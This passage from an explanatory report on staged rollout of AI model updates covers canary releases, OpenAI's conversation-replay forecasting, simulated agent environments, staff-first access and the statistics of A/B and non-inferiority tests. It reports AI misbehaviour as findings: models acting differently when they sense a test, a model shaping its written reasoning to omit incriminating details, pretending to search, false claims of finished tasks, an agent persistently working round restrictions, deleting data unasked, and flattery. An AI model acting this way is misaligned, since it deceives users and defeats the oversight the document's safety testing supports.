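Releasing everything at once doesn't avoid overlap either. Claude Code's lower default and its clearing bug were live together, and the faults each user saw depended on how they worked. Heavy users with long, idle sessions differed from other users in many ways, so comparing the two groups would have been misleading. If engineers had used flags to assign each change at random and record who had it, they could have compared sessions with and without it, even while the other change was live. Staging can make the effects of overlapping changes easier to separate, as long as the company keeps that record and limits how many changes run at once.

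A graduated rollout usually delays a repair by much less time than it takes to find the fault. The clearing bug was live for 15 days, and engineers spent more than a week of that finding and confirming the cause. A one-day canary for the fix would have made most users wait one more day. The misrouting of requests lasted a month, and a canary would have added a day to that too.

Developers should release some changes one at a time. If Anthropic had launched Opus 4.7 with the old prompt and held back the word limit for a week, users would have received wordy responses for a few more days, but engineers would have known that any drop in quality after that week was unlikely to come from the new model.

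## What can be learned before any user is exposed?

The argument for shipping early depends on the claim that some faults appear only in live use. In June 2026, OpenAI published evidence that a company can find many of these faults before release by running the new model on people's past conversations with the old one.

Traditional offline evaluations are a poor way to learn how a model will behave with real users. Test writers cover only the faults they think of, and they choose hard cases on purpose, so a model that fails one test in twenty might fail one real request in a thousand or one in a million. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and if a model behaves well for that reason, its score is a poor guide to what users will get. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations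 came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of the real ones. The format, such as an exam-style question, often revealed that a conversation was a test.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its alternative Deployment Simulation. It has seven steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
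2. Discard the reply that the current model gave.
3. Have the candidate model write a new reply to the same conversation.
4. Search the new replies, using automated tools, for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Write grading instructions for each fault, old or new, and then stop changing them.
6. Count how often each fault occurs. That rate is the forecast.
7. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

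The pharmacy could test its 40-word rule this way in an afternoon. It would rerun 2,000 of last week's questions about medicines through the chatbot with the new line in its prompt, then count how many answers include a question about what else the customer is taking. If the count fell from 600 to 30, the pharmacy would have found the fault before any customer got a worse answer.

Replaying conversations still depends on live use, because a company with no users has nothing to replay. That is a fair point in defense of iterative deployment. But the conversations come from a version people were already using, so no user has to try the candidate.

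### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task, and used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers froze the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results.

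The sample covered only the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, and only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded conversations with file attachments and all traffic from business accounts and the API, so a pharmacy that had built its chatbot through the API would need to run its own replay.

The researchers first tested whether the method could predict if a fault would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. Among faults whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. These 13 cases come from three launches and include only disallowed content, because OpenAI had no challenging prompts for the other faults. Across all tracked faults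 with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a release manager needs to know how often a forecast of a large change is correct. For disallowed content, this can be roughly estimated from the published rates. When the simulated rates for the old and new models differed by a factor of at least 1.5, the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of 12 cases.

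The forecast rates were also fairly close to the true rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Some were much further off. The table shows three good and three bad forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
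| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting information as true after reasoning that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

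For the last three faults, a company that compared the forecast with the current rate would have expected an improvement, but its users would have got a worse model.

Errors like these help explain why the GPT-5.4 forecasts were, on average, no better than assuming that each fault would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 faults, including 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed at least 1.5-fold but only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. In many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, and there a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. So the method is most useful for a model that differs noticeably from the last one, and adds little for a minor revision.

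The fault in the table's last row, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT during the period. When the researchers later audited simulated GPT-5.1 replies, they found that the audit would have revealed the fault before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation underestimated how often the fault occurred by a factor of 21, which was its worst forecast.

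To find out why, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Many of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, not a change in what users were asking. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulated environment but have less control over what people ask.

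A harder problem is that the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. If they can't recognise a fault, they will find almost no cases of it before or after release, and the forecast will look very accurate. The search for new faults has a similar weakness. The team concluded that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 3 in 100,000. That conclusion assumes the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and one rediscovered fault is weak evidence for this.

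Developers can also easily lose the ability to carry out the last step, checking the forecasts. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. Without that check, a forecast is no better as evidence than any other offline score.

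### Simulating agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. If a company let an untested agent run commands on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to detect. But without working tools, the agent wouldn't behave as it would in real use.

OpenAI uses a second language model to write the responses that the tools would have given. This model has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of earlier commands and their results. It can also read from network services but not change anything on them. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used a coding agent. A judge model then compared real and simulated versions of the same work and tried to pick the real one. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge picked the simulation 11.6%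 of the time. With all of the information, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

There is some evidence that such forecasts come true. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. When staff used GPT-5.6, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6, so the forecast was not purely a prediction.

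The results for the next model were harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 on 54,218 simulated staff tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 received 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

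OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is reassuring only if a model that suspects a test mentions it in its written reasoning. According to the same system card, Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 could and is less likely to include incriminating details in it.

### A version for outsiders

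Conversations with ChatGPT are private, so regulators and academics can't repeat OpenAI's study. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

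Forecasts from WildChat were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest. In the main study, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its real rate, even though the original conversations could not have contained it.

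Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it made estimates of how often a model concealed its uncertainty about three times worse.

The public data is much weaker for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or wrongly claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. An outsider can use WildChat to check how a chatbot answers ordinary questions, but would learn little from it about a program like Claude Code. Even the chatbot check can't be done before a release unless the company provides the candidate model.

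### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the candidate model writes one reply to a recorded conversation and then stops, so we don't learn how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. One reply may therefore be enough to measure the faults they tracked, since a grader can recognise most of them in a single answer. But it can't reveal how a long conversation, or a month of conversations, affects a person.

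A company can partly fill this gap with simulated users, where a second model plays a person in distress and responds to whatever the chatbot writes. In OpenAI's mental health tests of this kind, 98.5% of GPT-5.4's replies were acceptable, compared with 82% of GPT-5.5's and 99.1% of GPT-5.6's. Such tests can clearly distinguish between models. But OpenAI built them from difficult cases, so they don't measure how often real users would get a bad reply. Tests with simulated users also can't show whether a chatbot leads people to lose sleep or neglect their friends.

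Users also adapt. When a model gains a new tool, people make requests that don't appear in the old conversations. Even without one, the mix of requests shifts with the seasons and the news, as OpenAI warned when it used the method for GPT-5.5. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a fault often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though the largest changes came between models. Some of the weekly variation may have come from edits to the system prompt. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

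Testing can miss very rare faults simply because the sample may not contain the conversations that trigger them. OpenAI puts the lowest detectable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. If 500 million people each had one conversation in a week, it would happen about 50 times.

Researchers could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and correct the estimate for the skewed sample. Williams and colleagues propose this but have not yet built it into the method. Oversampling would not help much against attackers, because they change their approach when the model changes. A company also needs red-teaming to find what attackers could do, with people or programs trying to make the model misbehave.

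### Would replay have caught the flattery?

OpenAI's study covers 20 faults, but flattery is not one of them. The two closest are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs. For both, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was slightly below the rate for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate rose, from 12.6 to 32.1 for emotional reliance and from 3.5 to 5.2 for delusions. These are only two faults in one release, and the second is rare enough that chance could explain some of its increase.

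Replay with a grader for unearned praise would probably have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because it was common and obvious in single replies. But someone would first have had to think of checking for flattery, or the automated search would have had to recognise it as a fault. Some of OpenAI's testers had already noticed that the model's tone was off, which could have prompted such a check.

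A slow increase in flattery over several updates would be harder to see, since each version would look only slightly worse than the last. A company could detect it by testing every new version on the same conversations with the same grader. With such a test, OpenAI would have seen that GPT-4o's March version was already more flattering than earlier ones.

Replaying logged conversations cannot show how a candidate model's flattery would build within a conversation, because the user's messages were replies to the old model. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has found a flaw in modern physics. The old model expresses doubt, and he replies more cautiously. The replay gives the candidate that cautious reply. If the candidate had answered his first message, it might have praised his claim, and his second message might have been about giving up his job.

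### Staff as the first users

A company can give an update to its own employees before any customer gets it. They use real tools for real work, can try things no test writer considered, and can report problems directly to the people who built the model.

The best example of what a developer can find at this stage is OpenAI's July 2026 account of the long-running model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Previous models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept looking for a way round it, and because it could work for days, it had many more chances to find one. OpenAI had designed its evaluations for models that work for shorter periods, so they missed this behaviour.

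OpenAI paused access and built tests from these failures. It found that as the model improved on the tests, the model also behaved more safely in actual use. Few offline evaluations have such good evidence behind them. The new monitor can stop a session and alert the person running it, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt people less often, which required watching people work with it. OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks between restoring limited access and publishing the account.

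OpenAI's replay of the earlier failures is weaker evidence than it looks. A replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did before, because its output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect.

Staff are also not typical users. OpenAI's employees often run models at the highest reasoning effort and give them long programming tasks, and the company cautions that results from internal use don't directly measure safety in public use. Few of them will ask a chatbot about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and they know more than most people about how a model's answers can mislead. Staff may not be using the same product as the public, as Anthropic found with the bug that impaired Claude Code's memory.

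The staff stage can also cause harm, even though few people take part in it. A coding agent inside an AI company may have access to valuable code and to the internet, so a fault can reach many systems, including other people's. OpenAI warns in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI published it after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's models misbehaved seriously while working on difficult cybersecurity test problems.

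OpenAI has since begun requiring evidence about its most capable agents before its own employees can use them. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and access was then restricted for an initial period before more staff could use them as coding agents. A monitoring system covers all the models' work with tools and alerts people who can stop it.

### Which faults still need live users?

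Testing before release should catch any fault that is fairly common and visible in a single reply, including unearned praise, missing warnings and most careless answers. A company that first learns of such a fault from its customers can't blame the limits of testing if it had suitable conversations to replay and didn't use them. Simulation or monitored use by staff should catch dangerous persistence in agents.

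Some serving faults appear only under real traffic. A replay on separate test machines would not have found the requests that Anthropic was sending to the wrong servers in 2025, because the fault was in the routing, not the model. Running the replay through the machines that serve customers would catch more serving faults, but it may still miss those that occur only when live traffic is heavy.

Faults in how people respond to the model are the hardest to find without live users. People may trust it too much, confide in it more, stop checking its work, or find a harmful use that nobody predicted. The pharmacy can use replay to count how many of the chatbot's shorter answers omit the question about other medicines, but not to find out whether customers who have got used to short answers will stop mentioning their other medicines unprompted. To learn that, it has to give the new version to some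 real customers and study what they write as well as what the chatbot answers.

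## How many users and days does each stage need?

When the pharmacy tries a new version of its chatbot on real customers, it has to choose how many customers to include and how long to run the trial. Including more customers helps it find a rare fault or a small change for the worse, but does little to reveal a harm that takes a month to develop.

### Ruling out a rare fault

Suppose the new version answers n questions and none of the answers is dangerous. Dangerous answers may still occur, because n may have been too small to include one. If each answer has probability p of being dangerous, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

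**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean answers. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 200,000, about the lowest that OpenAI's simulations can detect, takes 600,000 clean answers. At 400,000 questions a day, the pharmacy needs 150 days with a 1% canary, or a day and a half if every user gets the update.

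### Comparing two versions

Most faults already occur at some rate in the old version, so the company wants to know whether the update makes them more common. It has to accept two risks. One is a false alarm, usually held to 5%. The other is missing a real change. A test's power is its chance of detecting a change of a given size, and 80% is a common target. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the standard formula for the size of each group:

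**n = 2σ² · (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²**

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the measurement. The constants z₁ and z₂ come from the normal curve, and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. For a rare event, the variance is almost equal to its rate, so the two groups' rates added together can replace 2σ². To detect a rise from 10 to 20 bad answers per 100,000 conversations, the company needs

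**n = (0.0001 + 0.0002) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000**

conversations in each group. It would expect about 24 bad answers from the old version and 47 from the new one. Other rates give very different sizes.

| Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Conversations per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 200 | 23,500 |
| 10 | 20 | 235,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.35 million |
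| 10 | 12 | 4.3 million |
| 10 | 11 | 16.5 million |

Detecting a common fault takes very little traffic. In the pharmacy's replay of its 40-word rule, the share of answers that included a question about other medicines fell from 30% to 1.5%. By the formula, detecting a drop that large takes 22 answers from each version. The formula is only approximate for such small samples, but a few dozen answers would be plenty if someone counted how many included that question.

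A 1% canary also has the other 99% of users as its control group. That reduces the number of conversations the canary needs from 235,000 to about 157,000, but no further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the canary itself. A test with 1% of users on the new version needs about 25 times as much total traffic as one with 50% to reach the same precision, according to a formula from Xu and colleagues.

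LinkedIn therefore uses its early stages to guard against disasters, not to measure effects. It moves through 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% as fast as the risk allows, then stays at 50% for at least a week. Even with millions of daily visitors, it runs short of users because 60% of its experiments affect fewer than a tenth of those visitors.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose the pharmacy runs a 1% canary for a week, which gives 28,000 questions, and compares it with a control group of the same size. If the update doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the control group will contain about three dangerous answers and the canary group about six. The test has only about a 16% chance of finding a significant difference, so the engineers would probably miss the increase and might release the update.

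Advancing updates unless someone proves harm therefore rewards weak tests. A non-inferiority test fixes this. The company decides beforehand how much worse the new version may be, a limit called the margin. The test assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the update advances only if the data make that assumption implausible.

Spotify uses such tests for what it calls guardrail metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives the example of a feature meant to increase music listening time. Podcast listening is a guardrail because Spotify does not want people to listen to more music but fewer podcasts.

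Suppose the pharmacy's old version gives 10 dangerous answers per 100,000 and the pharmacy sets a margin of 5 more. If the new version is in fact equally safe, showing this with 80% power takes

**n = 0.0002 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.00005² ≈ 494,000**

conversations per group. The constant 1.645 replaces 1.96 because only a change for the worse matters. With half its customers on each version, the pharmacy would have enough data in two and a half days. A week-long 1% canary would almost certainly fail this test, which is the right result for a canary that has shown so little.

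The team has to set the margin before it sees the data, because afterwards it can choose one that its update meets. Setting the margin also requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which can't be calculated from the data. For the pharmacy, 5 more dangerous answers per 100,000 means 20 more a day once everyone has the update.

In LinkedIn's early stages, by contrast, the burden is on showing that an update is too risky. If the algorithm can't decide after seven days, it recommends moving to the next stage. LinkedIn also accepts up to a 20% chance of passing an update that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking one that is not. Xu and colleagues defend this on the grounds that LinkedIn has other ways to identify bad experiments quickly. That is reasonable for a broken page, but bad advice about medicines may go unnoticed, so developers of a medical chatbot should hold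 back an update if its test is undecided.

### Looking at the results early

These formulas assume that engineers analyse the data once, at the end. In practice they have to check sooner, because leaving a harmful canary running until its planned end would be indefensible. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If engineers apply an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will stop about 19% of harmless updates. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* calls this "peeking". Peeking is more dangerous with a non-inferiority test, because a team that checks daily and advances at the first pass will release too many bad updates.

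Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single-look test would. A group-sequential test divides the 5% false-alarm rate among a limited number of looks, and the company has to estimate the final sample size in advance. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) offers an alternative, a p-value designed to remain valid whenever someone looks and whenever they stop.

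That freedom reduces statistical power. Spotify simulated tests with 14 looks at the data and a moderate effect. Group-sequential tests detected the effect at least 90% of the time when the planned sample size was correct, while always-valid tests detected it about 70% of the time. Spotify estimates that group-sequential tests need a few percent more data and always-valid tests need as much as 50% more.

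Always-valid methods suit faults that software can count as they happen. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes the one Netflix uses for canaries. In one canary, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. In another, videos took longer to start, and the test detected the delay after about 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

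Netflix's method also stops the canary test once it establishes, with the chosen confidence, that any difference is too small to matter. It compares all the delays instead of only the average, because a few very long waits can be unacceptable even when the average has not moved. An AI company has the same reason not to rely on an average rating, which can hide a few dreadful answers.

A group-sequential test is better for answers that people or slower software grade in daily batches. A company can run both kinds of test on the same canary, one to catch outages within minutes and the other to decide after a week whether the answers are good enough.

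### Many measures at once

A company that watches eight unrelated metrics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of metrics, but whether an update needs it depends on what the metrics are for.

If an update can advance because any one of several metrics improved, each extra metric adds another chance of advancing it by mistake, so the company has to divide its significance threshold among those metrics. If every guardrail must pass, an extra guardrail can only make release harder, and Schultzberg shows that guardrail tests need no such correction. If the company would abandon an update because any metric got worse, it does need to correct those tests across all the metrics.

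Guardrails have the opposite problem, because each one added makes a harmless update more likely to fail. With ten independent guardrails, each at 80% power, a harmless update passes all of them only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. To raise that to 80%, the company has to give each test 98% power. In the pharmacy's non-inferiority test, that increases each group from 494,000 conversations to about 1.1 million.

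LinkedIn watches more than a hundred metrics and doesn't require all of them to pass. In the early stages, it moves to the next stage if no metric looks clearly too risky and at least 80% look tolerable. For an AI company, the undecided metrics (up to 20%) could include the only one that tracks people in distress, so a few measures of serious harm should each have to pass.

### Repeat users and imperfect graders

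A company learns less from ten conversations with one person than from ten with different people. A user who asks about one rare illness will keep asking about it, so if the model gets it wrong, the company counts the same fault repeatedly. When each user contributes m conversations, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ runs from 0 for unrelated conversations to 1 for identical ones. With ten conversations per user and ρ at 0.3, the factor is 3.7, which raises the required sample from 235,000 conversations per group to about 870,000.

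Counting users instead of conversations avoids much of this problem. The company measures the share of users who got at least one bad answer in a fixed period. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that standard sequential tests can raise too many false alarms when each user's total keeps growing during the test, so the period has to be fixed.

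Automated graders add a larger error. Suppose a grader catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand. At a true rate of 10 dangerous answers per 100,000, it flags 9 dangerous answers and about 100 safe ones. If an update doubles the true rate, the flags rise only from 109 to 118. Detecting that increase takes about 2.2 million conversations per group, more than nine times as many as with a perfect grader.

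*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct a measured rate for both kinds of error. The correction gives the right estimate on average but doesn't restore the lost precision. Having people read the flagged answers recovers more of it. A group of 235,000 conversations would produce only about 256 flags, and once reviewers had removed the false ones, the original sample size would be nearly enough. Privacy rules may prevent this review, as they did when Anthropic investigated its serving faults.

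More data can't correct for a grader that treats the two versions differently. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through a case in which an update raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points, to 65%. The grader recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style has changed. The measured share falls by 0.25 points. Collecting more conversations would only make the company more confident in the false conclusion that the update made answers worse.

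The same error can hide a real decline. People therefore have to check a sample of the grader's verdicts from both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a check on one model holds for another, and warns that when two models are almost equal, a small leftover bias can make the worse one look better.

### When more users can't replace more days

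A one-day test overrepresents heavy users because they are the most likely to visit that day. People may also react to a new feature because it is new. LinkedIn's week-long stage at 50% of users addresses both problems, and running it longer adds little precision because most of the later visitors are the same people. But dependence on a chatbot or withdrawal from friends can take longer than a week to develop.

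In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to eager for friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

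Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Participants became sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the friendlier versions. After the month, those who had talked to a friendlier version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In a separate trial, 1,506 people each had a single conversation, and a month later the version they had used made no detectable difference to that inclination.

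A one-day A/B test of a million people would have measured the friendlier versions' appeal very precisely, but would probably have missed the attachment. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health in four weeks, but that may also be too short a time to show one.

Such trials don't need enormous groups because they score everyone on a scale instead of waiting for a rare event. The same formula gives about 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, three weeks of conversations were enough to make people nearly as likely to take personal problems to a sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family. Most participants given a choice of styles chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel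 most understood.

The design of a long trial matters as much as its length. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

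*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) fills that gap by randomly assigning some regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. A browser extension blocked the sites, and the researchers checked for violations. Across 625 people in two waves, stopping reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. This is good evidence about the effects of using an assistant at all, but it can't show which of many updates caused the harm.

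Longer studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 answered again about a year later. Among those 439, sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but the study did not assign anyone at random. The researchers corrected for the dropouts, though no correction can fully recover what happened to the people who left.

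Benefits can also be slow to appear. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a well-being app, users reported more positive emotions than the control group at week 4, and the gap was wider at week 6. A company that judged such a feature after seven days might withdraw a useful one.

A company that updates its model every two weeks can't finish a six-week trial of each update before the next one arrives. It can instead release an update and keep a small random group on the old version. LinkedIn sometimes holds back about 5% of users for over a month, but Xu and colleagues say that nobody learns anything from most such tests because they lack a clear aim.

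If a company keeps a group of users on the old model through several updates, comparing them with other users shows the updates' combined effect, including any gradual drift towards flattery. The result comes too late to stop the releases, but it can still lead the company to reverse course.

### What a 1% canary could show about people in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, a figure that Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. A 1% canary would have contained about 8 million people. The table gives the number of them who would normally show each sign in a week, and the smallest rise that a one-week comparison with all other users could detect with 80% power.

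| Sign | Share of weekly users | Expected in the canary | Smallest detectable rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 5,600 people | 215 people (3.8%) |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 12,000 people | 310 people (2.6%) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 12,000 people | 310 people (2.6%) |

The canary would be excellent for measurement, but it would also give an unproven model to at least 12,000 people who might be in danger or unusually attached to it. The number is probably well over 20,000, because the groups overlap only partly.

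A canary that large would be hard to justify if the company only wanted to detect a big change. To detect a doubling in signs of psychosis or mania, it would need about 22,400 users, of whom 16 would normally show those signs. To detect a 10% rise, it would need 1.2 million. The company should choose the smallest rise it needs to detect before it picks a percentage.

The figures are less certain than the arithmetic makes them appear. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change materially, and accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, repeats the attachment figure but is not a second measurement of it. When clinicians judged whether the model's answers in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

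A change in these shares would also be hard to interpret. Most people in crisis were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT. If a new model is easier to confide in, more of them may mention suicide, which could be an improvement. If it is cold, fewer may mention it, and the metric would look better while people who needed help went without it. How well the model replies to these people is a more useful measure than how many there are.

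### The rarer the harm, the larger the group

The number of people a test exposes depends on how rare the harm is, but the number it harms hardly does. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a company has to expose enough people for it to happen three times on average. To detect a doubling with a small canary and a large control group, the canary needs about 2p × 7.84 / p² users, where p is the old rate. The update causes p extra cases per user, so the rate cancels out:

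**extra cases = 2 × 7.84 ≈ 16**

To reliably detect a doubling of a harm that affects one user in a million each week, the canary needs about 16 million people for a week. For a harm that affects one in a thousand, it needs about 16,000. In both cases, the update has harmed about 16 extra people by the time the test has enough data. Detecting a 10% rise takes more harm, about 86 extra cases. Sequential tests reduce the number of extra cases when the effect is large, because they stop sooner.

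A company can easily justify a test that produces 16 cases of harm if each is a rude reply, but no company could defend a test designed to count deaths. Rollout methods that try to limit risk face the same conflict between protecting users and detecting harm. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) suggests that when several metrics require different sample sizes, a cautious company can use the smallest. That protects users during the test, but the smallest sample is also the least likely to reveal the rarest harms.

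When a harm is too rare to measure directly, the best option is to measure something more common that comes before it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the old model's replies to suicidal users are poor, and the company wants to detect a rise to 15%. It needs about 680 replies to suicidal users from each version. A live canary of about 450,000 users would include that many suicidal users in a week. Replaying old conversations could supply the replies without exposing users to the new model.

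This works only if poor replies predict harm. Schultzberg proposes testing that kind of link by checking whether, across many past updates, changes in an offline score matched changes in user outcomes. The link can be very weak. In 183 experiments with news headlines, an automated grader's clarity scores explained only about 2% of the variation in how much clicks rose or fell. The grader's precision didn't help because it was measuring something different from what made people click.

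### Developers with little traffic

Few developers have OpenAI's 800 million users. Suppose a company with 20,000 weekly users gives an update to 1% of them. At OpenAI's rates, that group of 200 would include someone with signs of psychosis or mania about one week in seven. Even if the company split all its users evenly between the old and new versions, it would expect about 7 such people in each half, and could reliably detect an increase only if the number in the updated half rose to about 22.

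A company also can't easily replace live tests with offline scores. Schultzberg's worked example uses records of 200 earlier updates to determine when an offline improvement can be relied on, yet four out of five new updates still need an A/B test. A company that starts releasing updates on offline scores alone has to keep live-testing a random sample of them, or it will not notice when the scores stop predicting results.

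A small developer can still use a canary to limit the damage from obvious faults. If its users have agreed, it can also have someone read every conversation in the canary, which OpenAI can't do. For rarer faults, it has to rely on evidence from the company that supplies the model. That evidence covers the model's weights but not the developer's own system prompt or tools, which the developer has to test by replay and with simulated users.

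The developer should also say how little a clean result proves. After 2,000 conversations without a dangerous answer, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 670 conversations would produce one.

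## What should each stage have to show, judged by drug trials?

A company that knows how many users a stage needs still has to decide what results it needs before exposing more people. Drug developers have faced this decision for decades, and regulators make them settle most of it before anyone takes the drug.

### What each phase is for

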